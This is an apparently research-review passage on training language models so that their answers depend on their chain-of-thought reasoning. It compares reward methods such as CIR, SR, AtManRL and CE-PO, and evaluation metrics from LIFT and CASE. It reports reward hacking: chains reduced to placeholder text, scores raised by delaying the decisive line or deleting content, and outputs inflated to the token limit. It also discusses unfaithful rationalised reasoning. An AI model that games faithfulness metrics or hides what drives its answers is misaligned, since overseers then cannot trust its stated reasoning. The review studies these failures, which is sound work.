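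PORT and FRIT both replace steps to make pairs for DPO, but PORT rejects a step because its numbers are wrong, whereas FRIT rejects a chain because its steps failed to affect the answer. In PORT's training data, the earlier steps are always correct. The model never has to choose an answer after a corrupted step, so a model that computes 72 directly from the question can do as well on the final pair as one that takes it from the second step.

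Lahlou and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test whether the answers depended on the steps. PORT may still have increased that dependence, since rewarding correct steps did so in the CSR experiments. Altering operators in Falcon2-11B's chains before and after PORT would show whether better arithmetic in the steps also gives them more influence on the answer.

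## Can the effect of reasoning be used as a reward in reinforcement learning?

Fine-tuning on tested steps relies on labels that go out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning largely avoids this problem, because the model writes new reasoning chains throughout training and a program can test each one as it appears. But the program usually gives only an outcome reward, which depends on the final answer and not on the chain.

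*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, by Qinan Yu, Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues at Stanford, measured how outcome rewards affect the reasoning chain, then tried adding a reward for the chain's effect on the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles whose answers a program can check, with 20,000 examples per task. They tracked two scores. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes when the chain stops early. Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a second model gets the same answer from the chain with and without the question.

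### What outcome rewards did to the chains

Outcome rewards didn't consistently raise or lower either score. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so cutting the reasoning short barely changed the probability of the answer. Tasks that began with low scores rarely improved. The rank correlation between a task's initial and final scores was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

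Some chains became almost empty. On puzzles that require a series of operations on a grid of numbers, Qwen's accuracy improved while its chains shrank to a loose restatement of the instructions. After the same training on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

The Stanford group suspected that the models could learn such tasks without reasoning, so they repeated the training with a prompt that asked for only the answer. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was about 5 points less accurate, on average, than the one that answered directly. On tasks where either score ended high, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points. The low scores therefore came mostly from tasks where the model didn't need a chain of thought, and an outcome reward gives it no incentive to use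 one on those tasks.

Both scores did rise reliably where training added more than 50 points of accuracy. The gain on the hardest problems in MATH was nearly that large. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. But a chain that *Outcome Rewards* prints from this run shows that a good score is weak evidence of good reasoning. The problem is to find the area of the region above y = |x| and below y = 3 − |x|, which is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. The trained model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), took half of 6 × 1.5, and also got 4.5. The outcome reward gives this chain full marks, and SR probably would too, since anyone who follows the steps arrives at 4.5.

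### How CIR works

For a chain of T tokens, let p_k be the probability that the model gives to its own answer after the question and the first k tokens of the chain, and p_T the probability after the whole chain. Then

CIR = (1/T) Σ_{k=1}^{T} JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If m is the average of p and q, and H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), then

JS(p, q) = H(m) − ½[H(p) + H(q)]

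Suppose the probability of Tom having 36 apples is 0.10 at some point in the chain and 0.95 at the end. The average is 0.525, and the divergence is 0.692 − ½(0.325 + 0.199), or about 0.43 nats. (A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, and 0.43 nats is 0.62 bits.)

Calculating this at every token is too slow for training, so the Stanford group cut each chain at ten evenly spaced points and average the results. This makes CIR depend heavily on where the decisive line appears. Suppose the probability stays at 0.10 until one line raises it to 0.95. CIR is 0.39 if that line comes after nine of the ten cuts, 0.26 if it comes after six, and only 0.04 if it comes after one, even though the answer depends equally on the reasoning in all three cases. A model can therefore raise its CIR by delaying the decisive line or by dropping the text that used to follow it.

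### How sufficiency works

To calculate SR, a program deletes the answer wherever it appears in the chain. GPT-4o-mini then reads the chain twice, once with the question and once without, with instructions to follow the steps exactly and report the resulting answer. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. For example, "20 − 8 = 12; 2 × 12 = 24; 12 + 24 =" scores 1 because it leads to 36 either way, while "Work out how many are left, then add twice as many" scores 0 because it leads to 36 only with the question.

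SR measures whether another model can follow the chain. It doesn't test whether the steps are true or whether the model that wrote them used them. That model could take 36 directly from the question and still write perfect steps. The chain with 28 and 56 scores 1 because it leads to 84 both times. When GPT-4.1-mini was the reader instead, the changes in SR over training correlated at 0.97 with the original changes, so the choice of reader made little difference, at least between similar models.

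### Adding the scores to the reward

The new reward for an attempt is the outcome reward plus a weight times its score:

reward = outcome + β · CIR, or reward = outcome + α · SR

The Stanford group tried several weights and found that 1.0 gave the best balance in both cases. Here is how the CIR version would rank four attempts at one question under GRPO, which compares each reward with the group average.

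| Attempt | Outcome | CIR | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, chain matters | 1 | 0.40 | 1.40 | +1.27 |
| Correct, chain barely matters | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | +0.61 |
| Wrong, chain matters | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.61 |
| Wrong, chain barely matters | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.27 |

Correct answers still rank above wrong ones. But if all four attempts were wrong, the outcome rewards would be equal and CIR alone would determine the advantages. Training would then make reasoning chains that strongly influence a wrong answer more likely. CIR alone would also determine the advantages if all four attempts were correct, but that is less worrying.

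On the eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, each reward raised its own score well above the level reached with outcome rewards alone, while accuracy stayed about the same. These gains are expected, since training targeted the scores directly. More interestingly, each reward also tended to raise the other score. With CIR as the reward, GPT-4o-mini could more often recover the answer from the chain alone, although the CIR reward does not require this. The same happened with the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. In a separate check, a judge model found concrete steps and calculations in more of the chains.

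A model could exploit SR by copying the question into its chain, because GPT-4o-mini would then have the question on both readings. To check for this, the Stanford group also calculated SR–, a stricter score, after removing both the answer and paraphrases of the question from the chain. The gains remained, so copying the question doesn't explain them.

Some of the new chains are still very poor. When asked for the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate, the model trained with CIR wrote two lists of about twenty apparently random three-digit numbers and concluded that the answer was 557. A chain like this could earn a high CIR, because 557 is almost impossible to predict until the model has written it.

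In another example, the model trained with CIR had to count the ones in the binary form of 102,202,527. It wrote the wrong binary number and then reported 16 ones, when the correct count is 17. The number it wrote contains far fewer than 16 ones, so the count can't have come from its digits. The line that states the count may well have determined the final answer, and CIR would give the chain credit for that even though the calculation before it didn't produce the count.

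### Starting from expert chains

The Stanford group also tried fine-tuning on good reasoning chains before running reinforcement learning with only an outcome reward. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the chains for the same eight tasks, as if teaching a student. The fine-tuning covered only the reasoning, not the answers. The table gives approximate scores at the end of reinforcement learning.

| Expert chains | CIR | SR |
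|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even a handful of chains had a large effect, and 64 raised CIR as much as 512 did. Nobody had tested or selected these chains for causal importance. Ley and colleagues, by contrast, got only marginal gains from fine-tuning on chains with high dependence scores, but they did no reinforcement learning afterwards. Here the scores kept rising during reinforcement learning. Plausibly, the expert chains gave the model a working method for tasks it couldn't otherwise do well, and the outcome reward then favoured attempts that used it. Final accuracy was also higher with more expert chains.

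The main advantage of adding a CIR or SR reward is that it doesn't need an expert. But it can only strengthen chains that the model already writes some of the time. If none of the model's attempts at a grid puzzle contains a useful intermediate grid, the reward can't reinforce one.

### A second trial of the CIR reward

*CRoS* got a much worse result when it added CIR to the outcome reward for a different model, Gemma-3-4B. It trained the model on two kinds of ReasoningGym puzzle, one about family and work relationships and one about filling in number grids, and gave the extra reward only for correct answers. A dependence reward in *Why2Speak* also failed.

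Training with CIR shortened the chains from an average of 1,331 tokens to 316, whereas training with outcome rewards alone lengthened them to 1,890. A judge model rated 31% of the steps in the CIR chains as informative, compared with 52% under outcome rewards, and only 30% of the CIR chains explicitly derived the final answer. Accuracy on unseen tasks also fell. A simpler reward, based on how often the answer changed after truncation, had much the same effect, producing chains of 350 tokens.

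*CRoS* explains this as a way of exploiting the test. If a chain contains little information, the final answer is closer to a guess and is likely to change wherever someone cuts the chain. CIR then goes up even though the model is reasoning less.

The CIR reward improved chains in one experiment and removed most of their content in another, possibly because the chains started at different lengths. On the Stanford group's eight tasks, outcome rewards had left chains of a sentence or two, so almost any real calculation would raise CIR. Gemma already wrote over a thousand tokens, and removing text may have been the easier way to raise it. But the models and the puzzles also differed, and the choice of puzzles clearly matters. When *CRoS* trained Gemma on the number grids alone, the CIR reward did better on unseen tasks than the outcome reward. Adding SR to the CIR reward brought the average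 length back up to 1,376 tokens, presumably because a very short chain rarely lets another model work out the answer.

In place of CIR, *CRoS* proposes a reward based on its step-shuffling test. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the model's answer, s is the original chain and s̃₁ to s̃_M are shuffled versions, the score is

F = ℓ(s) − (1/M) Σ_j ℓ(s̃_j)

with M = 2 in the experiments. The scale of F varies a lot between questions, so the method ranks the correct attempts by F and rewards the rank. Four correct attempts would get −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 on top of the outcome reward. With the raw values of F, the method did worse than the outcome reward alone. With ranking, it did better, and the chains stayed long, at 1,762 tokens on average. Ranking also helped CIR, but not enough to match the outcome reward.

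### AtManRL's attention mask

Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *AtManRL*, look for influential tokens without cutting or rewriting anything. Their method weakens the model's attention to its chain and then learns which parts it has to restore:

1. The model writes a chain and an answer.
2. A program adds a negative number to the attention scores of every token in the chain, which reduces each token's influence on later text. The question stays fully visible.
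3. With the model's own parameters frozen, the program adjusts these numbers over 200 small steps to make the answer probable again. Tokens that the answer needs should move back towards zero, while the rest stay suppressed.
4. The program averages the numbers over the chain and adds the result to the outcome reward.

Höth and colleagues describe the average as a measure of how strongly the chain's tokens had to be restored. If six of ten tokens need restoring, the score would be about 0.6. Deleting the other four would raise it to 1.0, so a reward like this favours short chains by construction.

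The printed formula doesn't match that description. It divides each number by its starting value of −0.4, so a token that stays suppressed counts as 1 and a fully restored token counts as 0. A chain with no effect on the answer would leave every token suppressed and receive the highest possible reward. Subtracting the average from 1 would fix this. The code may already do so, because the trained models' chains changed in the intended direction.

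In the first experiments, with Llama-3.2-3B, chains were 44% shorter on GSM8K and 46% shorter on MMLU than with outcome rewards alone, and accuracy was about the same. On GSM8K, the share of tokens that were numbers rose from 11.4% to 16.8%, while common words such as "the" and "of" became rarer. Höth and colleagues had not yet tested whether the answers depended more on these chains. A penalty on length could also have produced shorter and denser text.

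Höth and colleagues address this objection in a revised version of the paper. They used AtManRL to train three other small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Granite-3.3-2B and Phi-4-mini, and compared them with models trained under length penalties of varying strength. They tested the models on GSM8K, MMLU, ProofWriter and QuestBench. At a given chain length, the AtManRL models changed their answers 3.9 to 4.0 percentage points more often after a mistake was planted in the chain. Their chains also mentioned a planted hint 5.7 to 7.7 points more often.

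These gains are small, but the comparison is good because it controls for the length of the chain, which the CIR experiments did not. Höth and colleagues found that both measures depend strongly on length, so a method that changes length will change the scores whether or not it changes how the model reasons.

### Rewarding coherent influence

*Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier, gradient-based method called CE-PO. The method aims to make the question influence the reasoning, and the question and reasoning together influence the answer. For each of these links, CE-PO calculates how a tiny change in the model's representation of each earlier token would change the log-probability of the later text, producing a matrix J with one row per token. For the direct link from question to answer, it subtracts an estimate of the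 influence that passes through the reasoning.

Raw gradients were easy to exploit as a reward. When Wang and colleagues used them to train Qwen3-4B, its outputs grew to the 2,048-token limit. To correct for this, CE-PO shuffles the tokens of the earlier text four times, recalculates the gradients, and removes from J the directions that dominate after shuffling. Shuffled text keeps its length and words but loses most of its meaning, so what remains of J should depend more on content. With the correction, outputs stayed well below the limit.

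CE-PO then turns each matrix into a number between 0 and 1:

S = σ₁² / ‖J‖²

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value of J, and ‖J‖² is the sum of the squares of all its singular values, which give the matrix's strength along its main directions. S measures how concentrated the influence is in one direction, not how strong it is. Singular values of 4 and 3 give an S of 16/25, or 0.64, and so do values of 0.04 and 0.03, although the influence is a hundred times weaker. A chain with almost no effect on the answer could therefore score as well as one that determines it.

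The full reward combines the three link scores with a, the similarity between the model's answer and the correct one:

R = (0.7·a^p + 0.1·S_QR^p + 0.1·S_RA^p + 0.1·S_QA^p)^(1/p)

The subscripts stand for question to reasoning, reasoning to answer, and question to answer. Wang and colleagues set p to 0.2, so one very low score lowers R sharply. With a at 0.9 and all three links at 0.5, R is 0.76. If the link from reasoning to answer drops to 0, R falls to 0.47, whereas an ordinary weighted average would fall only from 0.78 to 0.73. A stronger direct link from question to answer also raises R, although CASE and similar methods try to weaken that link.

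The table shows average accuracy (%) on four tests, covering mathematics, causal questions, legal cases and logic.

| Model | No training | GRPO, answer similarity only | GRPO, CE-PO reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 39.1 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.3 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42.2 | 42.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.2 | 31.2 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.6 | 43.8 | 49.4 |

Accuracy improved for all five models, but these tests can't show that the models depend on their reasoning any more than before, because they don't measure whether altering the reasoning changes the answer.

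The source of the gains is also unclear. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the three link scores, with no reward for the answer, it reached 46.9% accuracy, better than training on answer similarity alone. But when they removed any one link and moved its weight, a tenth of the total, to the answer, accuracy fell to between 28% and 32%, far below the untrained model. They attribute the drop to the model exploiting output length again. A reward this sensitive to its weights would need careful tuning on any new task.

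### Which step earned the reward?

Each of these methods produces one number for the whole attempt. GRPO then applies the same advantage to every token in it, as *GRIT* (2026), a paper on reasoning about images, points out. Suppose a chain about Tom's apples opens with "Let me think about this carefully", continues with the three calculations, and gets an advantage of +1.27. Training makes both the opening and the calculation 20 − 8 = 12 more likely. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* says this blurs the difference between pivotal and routine steps.

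Some of this evens out over many attempts, because the increases and decreases roughly cancel if the same opening appears equally often in high-scoring and low-scoring chains. But each group typically has only eight attempts, and chains differ in many ways at once, so a useless sentence can easily be rewarded for appearing alongside a useful one. A reward for a chain's overall effect therefore selects chains that contain something influential, and it can take a lot of training to isolate the influential part.

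The methods compute some of the missing information and then discard it. AtManRL learns a value for each token and then averages the values. CIR calculates ten probabilities along the chain, which show roughly where the answer settled. Rewarding each tenth of the chain for the change in probability across it would, like any truncation score, give most of the credit to the line that states the result.

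*GRAIL* (2026) scores each token by multiplying the token's vector, entry by entry, by the gradient of the final-answer loss with respect to that vector. The score is the length of the resulting vector. Tokens with higher scores get a larger share of the credit for the outcome. This method needs no separate model to judge the steps. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) changes the training update but not the rewards, for example by preventing the answer tokens from attending to the question while the model learns from its attempts.

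Gradient scores have the same limitation as the fixed-suffix test because they hold the later text fixed. They can detect a token's influence on how the model processes later tokens internally, but they miss any influence the token has by causing the model to write different later tokens.

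## Do trained models depend more on their full reasoning when it is cut short?

Truncation is a fairer test of training methods that didn't use it. CIR is a truncation score, so a model trained to raise CIR should do well on truncation tests whatever else it has learned. LIFT trains on planted facts, and CASE trains on whole counterfactual chains. If their models also fail to reach the answer more often when the reasoning is cut short, the effect of training extends beyond the type of alteration it used.

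LIFT's trained models do depend more on their full reasoning when it is cut short. CASE's scores also rise, but nearly all of the increase comes from the attention mask that hides the question. CASE's training alone lowers the average score.

### LIFT's truncation scores

Swaroop and colleagues cut each chain of reasoning before its first step, then before its second, and so on, and record how much the log-probability of the model's answer drops each time. A chain's score is the average of these drops. The comparison model is again the one they fine-tuned only on final answers. The margins are two standard errors.

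| Model | Task | Answers only | LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 3.95 ± 0.48 | 5.32 ± 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | SVAMP | 2.91 ± 0.64 | 4.55 ± 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 0.64 ± 0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 3.47 ± 0.44 | 4.66 ± 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | SVAMP | 1.93 ± 0.44 | 3.95 ± 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | StrategyQA | 0.15 ± 0.04 | 0.35 ± 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 2.54 ± 0.37 | 3.87 ± 0.43 |
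| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 1.54 ± 0.45 | 3.16 ± 0.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | StrategyQA | 0.15 ± 0.08 | 0.48 ± 0.10 |

All nine scores rose, and the two ranges don't overlap in any row. On GSM8K, a typical cut in the reasoning made Mistral's answer about 50 times less probable after answer-only training and about 200 times less after LIFT.

The truncation test gives the best evidence for LIFT, because it adds no out-of-place facts for the model to react to. On GSM8K, truncation scores rose proportionally less than scores on the regeneration test, which closely resembles LIFT's training. Qwen3-8B's truncation score rose by 34% and its regeneration score by 129%, so part of what LIFT teaches may be specific to planted facts. On StrategyQA, the proportional gains were large but the scores stayed low. A typical cut took away 14% of the probability of Qwen3-8B's answer before LIFT and 30% after it, which would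 seldom change the answer.

### CASE's scores

*CASE* reports the early-answering score as an area over the curve and the filler-token score as the share of answers that change, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell below gives the early-answering score, then the filler-token score. R1-7B is the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Task | Model | Untrained | Training only | Mask only | Both |
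|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.28 / 0.64 |
| ARC-Easy | Qwen3-8B | 0.02 / 0.54 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.56 | 0.29 / 0.59 |
| ARC-Easy | R1-7B | 0.10 / 0.56 | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.69 | 0.31 / 0.69 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.09 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.14 | 0.30 / 0.56 | 0.29 / 0.62 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-8B | 0.05 / 0.47 | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.23 / 0.51 | 0.27 / 0.53 |
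| ARC-Challenge | R1-7B | 0.18 / 0.52 | 0.20 / 0.35 | 0.36 / 0.66 | 0.34 / 0.70 |
| StrategyQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 / 0.71 | 0.22 / 0.33 | 0.59 / 0.71 | 0.68 / 0.93 |
| StrategyQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.93 | 0.25 / 0.95 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.54 / 1.00 |
| StrategyQA | R1-7B | 0.38 / 0.73 | 0.28 / 0.62 | 0.57 / 0.88 | 0.50 / 0.83 |
| LogiQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.25 / 0.35 | 0.38 / 0.63 | 0.41 / 0.65 |
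| LogiQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.30 / 0.37 | 0.31 / 0.40 | 0.46 / 0.61 | 0.46 / 0.66 |
| LogiQA | R1-7B | 0.57 / 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.62 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.78 |

Averaged over the 12 rows, the early-answering score is 0.22 with neither training nor the mask, 0.19 with training only, 0.40 with the mask only and 0.41 with both. The filler averages, in the same order, are 0.51, 0.34, 0.68 and 0.72. Training alone raised the early-answering score in seven rows, by at most 0.024, and lowered it in the other five, by up to 0.17.

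The fall in the filler scores may not reflect a real loss of dependence on the reasoning. Dots changed 54% of the untrained Qwen3-8B's answers on ARC-Easy, but its early-answering score there was only 0.02, even though that score includes a cut that removes all the reasoning. With chains of three sentences, a score of 0.02 would mean that removing all the reasoning changed at most about one answer in eight. The dots themselves must have disrupted the model's answers, and training seems to have removed that effect.

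The mask, however, raises both scores almost by construction. In the filler test, dots replace the reasoning and the mask keeps the answer tokens from attending to the question, so the model can use little besides the answer options, though the dots' internal states can still carry some information about the question. A blind guess among four options would differ from the original answer about 75% of the time. With the mask and no training, 51% to 69% of answers on the two ARC tasks changed. Hiding more of the question also raises scores. On StrategyQA, the trained Llama's early-answering score rose from 0.22 with none of the question hidden to 0.75 with 90% hidden.

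Masking the question probably also disrupts the model in some way besides removing information. When *CASE* deleted the question instead, the trained Llama scored only 0.07 on early answering and 0.37 on filler tokens for ARC-Easy, compared with 0.28 and 0.64 with the mask. Deletion removes at least as much information as masking, so if missing information were the whole explanation, the scores with deletion should have been at least as high. However, part of the question may have survived the deletion, as the odd direct-effect result for this variant might suggest.

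The next table gives scores in the same format for the rival methods, which do not use a mask, on two of the tasks. DUᶜ is a fine-tuning method from Ley and colleagues, and FoCus trains a model to extract a problem's conditions and use them in its reasoning.

| Task | Model | DUᶜ | FRODO | FoCus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.09 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.48 | 0.09 / 0.15 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-8B | 0.05 / 0.22 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.40 |
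| ARC-Challenge | R1-7B | 0.15 / 0.24 | 0.18 / 0.30 | 0.14 / 0.56 |
| StrategyQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26 / 0.38 | 0.19 / 0.38 | 0.22 / 0.79 |
| StrategyQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.17 / 0.37 | 0.17 / 0.29 | 0.42 / 0.86 |
| StrategyQA | R1-7B | 0.26 / 0.73 | 0.22 / 0.44 | 0.35 / 0.56 |

CASE beat all three on both measures in every row. The mask without any training did too, apart from one filler score.

FRODO's results on StrategyQA are more surprising because its models followed at least 96% of counterfactual chains there, yet both their scores in this table are lower than the untrained models'. They follow a chain when given one but can often give the same answer without it. FRODO's answer model always saw a complete chain in training, so its losses did not discourage it from answering from the question when the chain was missing.

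### What the 37% consists of

The 37% in *CASE* comes from a combined score. If F is the filler score, E the early-answering score, I the indirect effect and D the direct effect, then

combined score = [F · E · I · (1 − D)]^(1/4)

For each of the 12 pairs of model and task, *CASE* divides its combined score by that of the best alternative, with the untrained model included among the alternatives, and then averages the gains. The gains vary widely. With Qwen3-8B, they were 66% on ARC-Challenge and 8% on LogiQA.

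A product like this responds to proportional changes, so a measure that starts near zero can dominate it. Qwen3-8B's early-answering score on ARC-Easy rose from 0.021 to 0.286, which alone would nearly double the combined score. The combined score rose from 0.28 to 0.64. A good result on one measure can also hide a bad one on another. Llama's combined score on StrategyQA rose from 0.54 to 0.72 even though its direct effect got worse.

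Averaged over the 12 pairs, the combined score is 0.46 for the untrained models, 0.44 with training only, 0.65 with the mask only and 0.69 with both. Most of the 37% therefore comes from the mask, which changes how the model reads its input when it answers. Training adds about 0.04 when the mask is in place but does not improve the score on its own.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

LIFT's 4.66 and CASE's 0.54 come from different formulas, so the larger number does not mean a better result. The table below applies both formulas to the chain about Tom's apples, assuming the model answers 36 whenever it gives that answer a probability above one half.

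| Probability of 36 after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps | LIFT's average drop | CASE's early-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.83 |
| 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.95 | 7.55 | 0.83 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.99 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

The first and fourth chains get similar scores from LIFT and very different ones from CASE.

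The experiments differ in other ways. LIFT cuts between steps and never counts the full chain, while CASE cuts between sentences and counts both the empty chain and the full one. Both use the model's own answer as the reference, but LIFT tracks that answer's probability, while CASE checks only whether a new answer matches it. LIFT's models always choose the most probable token, whereas CASE's models sample at a temperature of 0.7, so some of their answers change by chance. LIFT's baseline was trained on answers, while CASE measures gains against untrained models or rival methods. Even the StrategyQA results aren't comparable, since at least some of LIFT's questions, such as the one about funeral music, come with the facts needed to answer them.

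### What else can raise a score

A log-probability drop grows when the model becomes surer of its answer after the full chain, as the last two rows of the table show. This effect alone can't explain LIFT's gains in arithmetic. Even the smallest gain, 1.19 for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, would typically require the comparison model to have given its own answer a probability of about 0.30 or less after reading the whole chain, which is implausible for an answer that the chain has just worked out. On StrategyQA, however, Qwen3-8B gained only 0.20, and a rise in the full-chain probability from 0.82 to nearly 1 would be enough to produce that. Reporting the probabilities before and after each cut separately would show whether this happened.

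A model's certainty after the full chain also doesn't show that it reasoned well. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) cut the chains of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B at several points on competition mathematics problems and sampled eight continuations from each. The answers became more uniform as the chain went on, and by the end they varied little whether the final answer was right or wrong. A chain that leads the model confidently to a wrong answer can therefore get a high truncation score.

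The arithmetic gains must come mostly from lower probabilities after the cut, but a log-probability score keeps growing even after the answer is lost (see the third row of the table). Before LIFT, a typical cut already made Mistral's answer about 50 times less probable. The average doesn't show whether LIFT's extra drop came from cuts that used to leave the answer intact or from cuts after which it was already lost.

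As with CIR, a model can also raise its score by putting the decisive line at the end or dropping the text after it. If the chain in the second row included a redundant check that 3 × 12 = 36, LIFT's average would be 2.21. A model that stopped writing the check would raise its score to 2.94 with the same calculation.

Where the conclusion appears in the text is a poor guide to when the model settles on it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) measured how often a model's internal answer probability had passed a threshold by the middle of the chain. Across 56 combinations of model and test, this rate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how closely the point where the model committed matched the point where the text reached its answer. A truncation score can show that a model commits late without showing that the commitment depended on the written argument.

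Easy questions leave little room for a model to depend on its reasoning. The untrained Llama got 92% of ARC-Easy right and had an early-answering score of 0.03. After answer-only training, Mistral got 72% of StrategyQA right without reasoning and 77% with it, and its truncation score was 0.21. On GSM8K, it got 8% right without reasoning and 50% with it, and its truncation score was 3.95. When a model can answer a question directly, the score can rise only if the model stops giving that answer when the reasoning is missing. The mask causes this by hiding the question. This is an improvement if the aim is a model that needs its reasoning, but it may not be if the aim is a model that uses reasoning when it helps.

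Finally, cutting the text can break the format of the answer. After CASE training, replacing the chain with dots changed 99.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers to true-or-false questions. A model that was guessing would repeat its earlier answer about half the time. It could differ almost every time only if it knew the answer and inverted it, or if it replied with something other than true or false. The second is much more likely, and *CASE* counts any different reply as a change. The untrained model's 92.6% change rate has the same problem.

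*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) found a clearer case, using a five-step reasoning format for questions where retrieved documents may be wrong. Stopping after the second step and forcing an answer cut accuracy from 78.1% to 32.6%. But average accuracy without documents or reasoning was 44.7%, so lost information can't explain the whole drop. The likely cause is that the model was stuck partway through the format and never reached the marker that introduces the final answer.

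### Checks against other evidence

Jia, Benton and Easley tested several measures of this kind in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They gave GPQA questions with hints to Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four judge models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) decided whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen and 54.3% for the distillation.

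One of their measures compares the model's answer distribution with and without access to the reasoning C, given the prompt P:

KL-Nec = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

A higher value should mean that the answer A depends more on the reasoning. The measure separated the two models clearly but in the wrong order, giving Qwen the lower value. Measures based on gradients and measures of how well an outside model could predict the answer from the chain both ordered the models correctly.

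This result bears directly on LIFT because, when a model is nearly certain of its answer after the full chain, KL-Nec almost equals the drop in that answer's log-probability when all the reasoning is removed, as in LIFT's first cut. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* masks attention to the reasoning instead of deleting it, but the quantity is otherwise much the same. The paper also found that a related KL measure, for the question's direct effect, became erratic when a trained model was nearly certain of its answers.

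Still, the test has two weaknesses. It compares only two models, so a useless measure would rank them correctly half the time. It also ranks them by whether they disclose using the hint, which is different from whether their answers depend on their reasoning. The hint stays in the prompt when the reasoning is removed, so a model that openly follows the hint can still give the same answer. Such a model would correctly get a low KL-Nec score even though it was honest about the hint.

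A comparison with human judgements found similar results on more data. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared several measures with human labels for 633 chains from two small open models. They report the probability that each measure ranks a random unfaithful chain below a random faithful one, where 0.5 is chance. A measure based on removing single steps scored 0.349. Another, based on how much the answer distribution shifts as each step is added, is close to a truncation test and scored 0.374. Both tended to rate the unfaithful chains as more faithful than the faithful ones.

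Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a rationalisation made to fit an answer no longer leads to it. Among correct answers, the step-removal score averaged 0.230 for chains labelled faithful and 0.405 for those labelled as rationalisations. The comparison is complicated by wrong answers, which received 69% of the unfaithful labels and on which neither score was detectably better than chance. The labels are also people's judgements, not a record of what the model computed, but the explanation fits the earlier finding that models depend less on reasoning they don't need.

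Zaman and Srivastava (2025) offer more favourable evidence in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They edit what a model believes, then give it two explanations for the same answer. If an edit makes the model treat Rome as the capital of France, an explanation that relies on Rome is faithful to the model and one that relies on Paris isn't. A measure succeeds if it scores the faithful explanation higher. The filler-tokens measure did best overall, though results varied by task and model.

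*CASE* cites Zaman and Srivastava as showing that filler tokens and early answering are among the most reliable measures, but the support for early answering is thin. In results that seem to come from an earlier version of their paper, it beat the chance level of 0.5 in only two of eight combinations of model and task, and one of those two scores was 0.501. They also found that measures based on probabilities did far better than those that only record whether the answer changed. For Qwen2.5-7B on fact-checking, the filler measure scored 0.824 with probabilities and 0.008 without, presumably because usually neither explanation changed the answer. *CASE* only records whether the answer changed, although averaging over 500 questions recovers some of the lost detail.

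The favourable and unfavourable findings are compatible because they involve different comparisons. Zaman and Srivastava compare two explanations within one model, so the model's confidence, its response to dots and its ability to answer without reasoning are the same for both and largely cancel out. Jia, Benton and Easley compare two models, which can differ in all of these respects. Testing a model before and after training also compares two models, and training can change any of these properties as well as the length of the chains. A score's success at choosing between explanations in one model is therefore weak evidence that it can measure what training has achieved.

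## What do these methods cost in accuracy and computing time?

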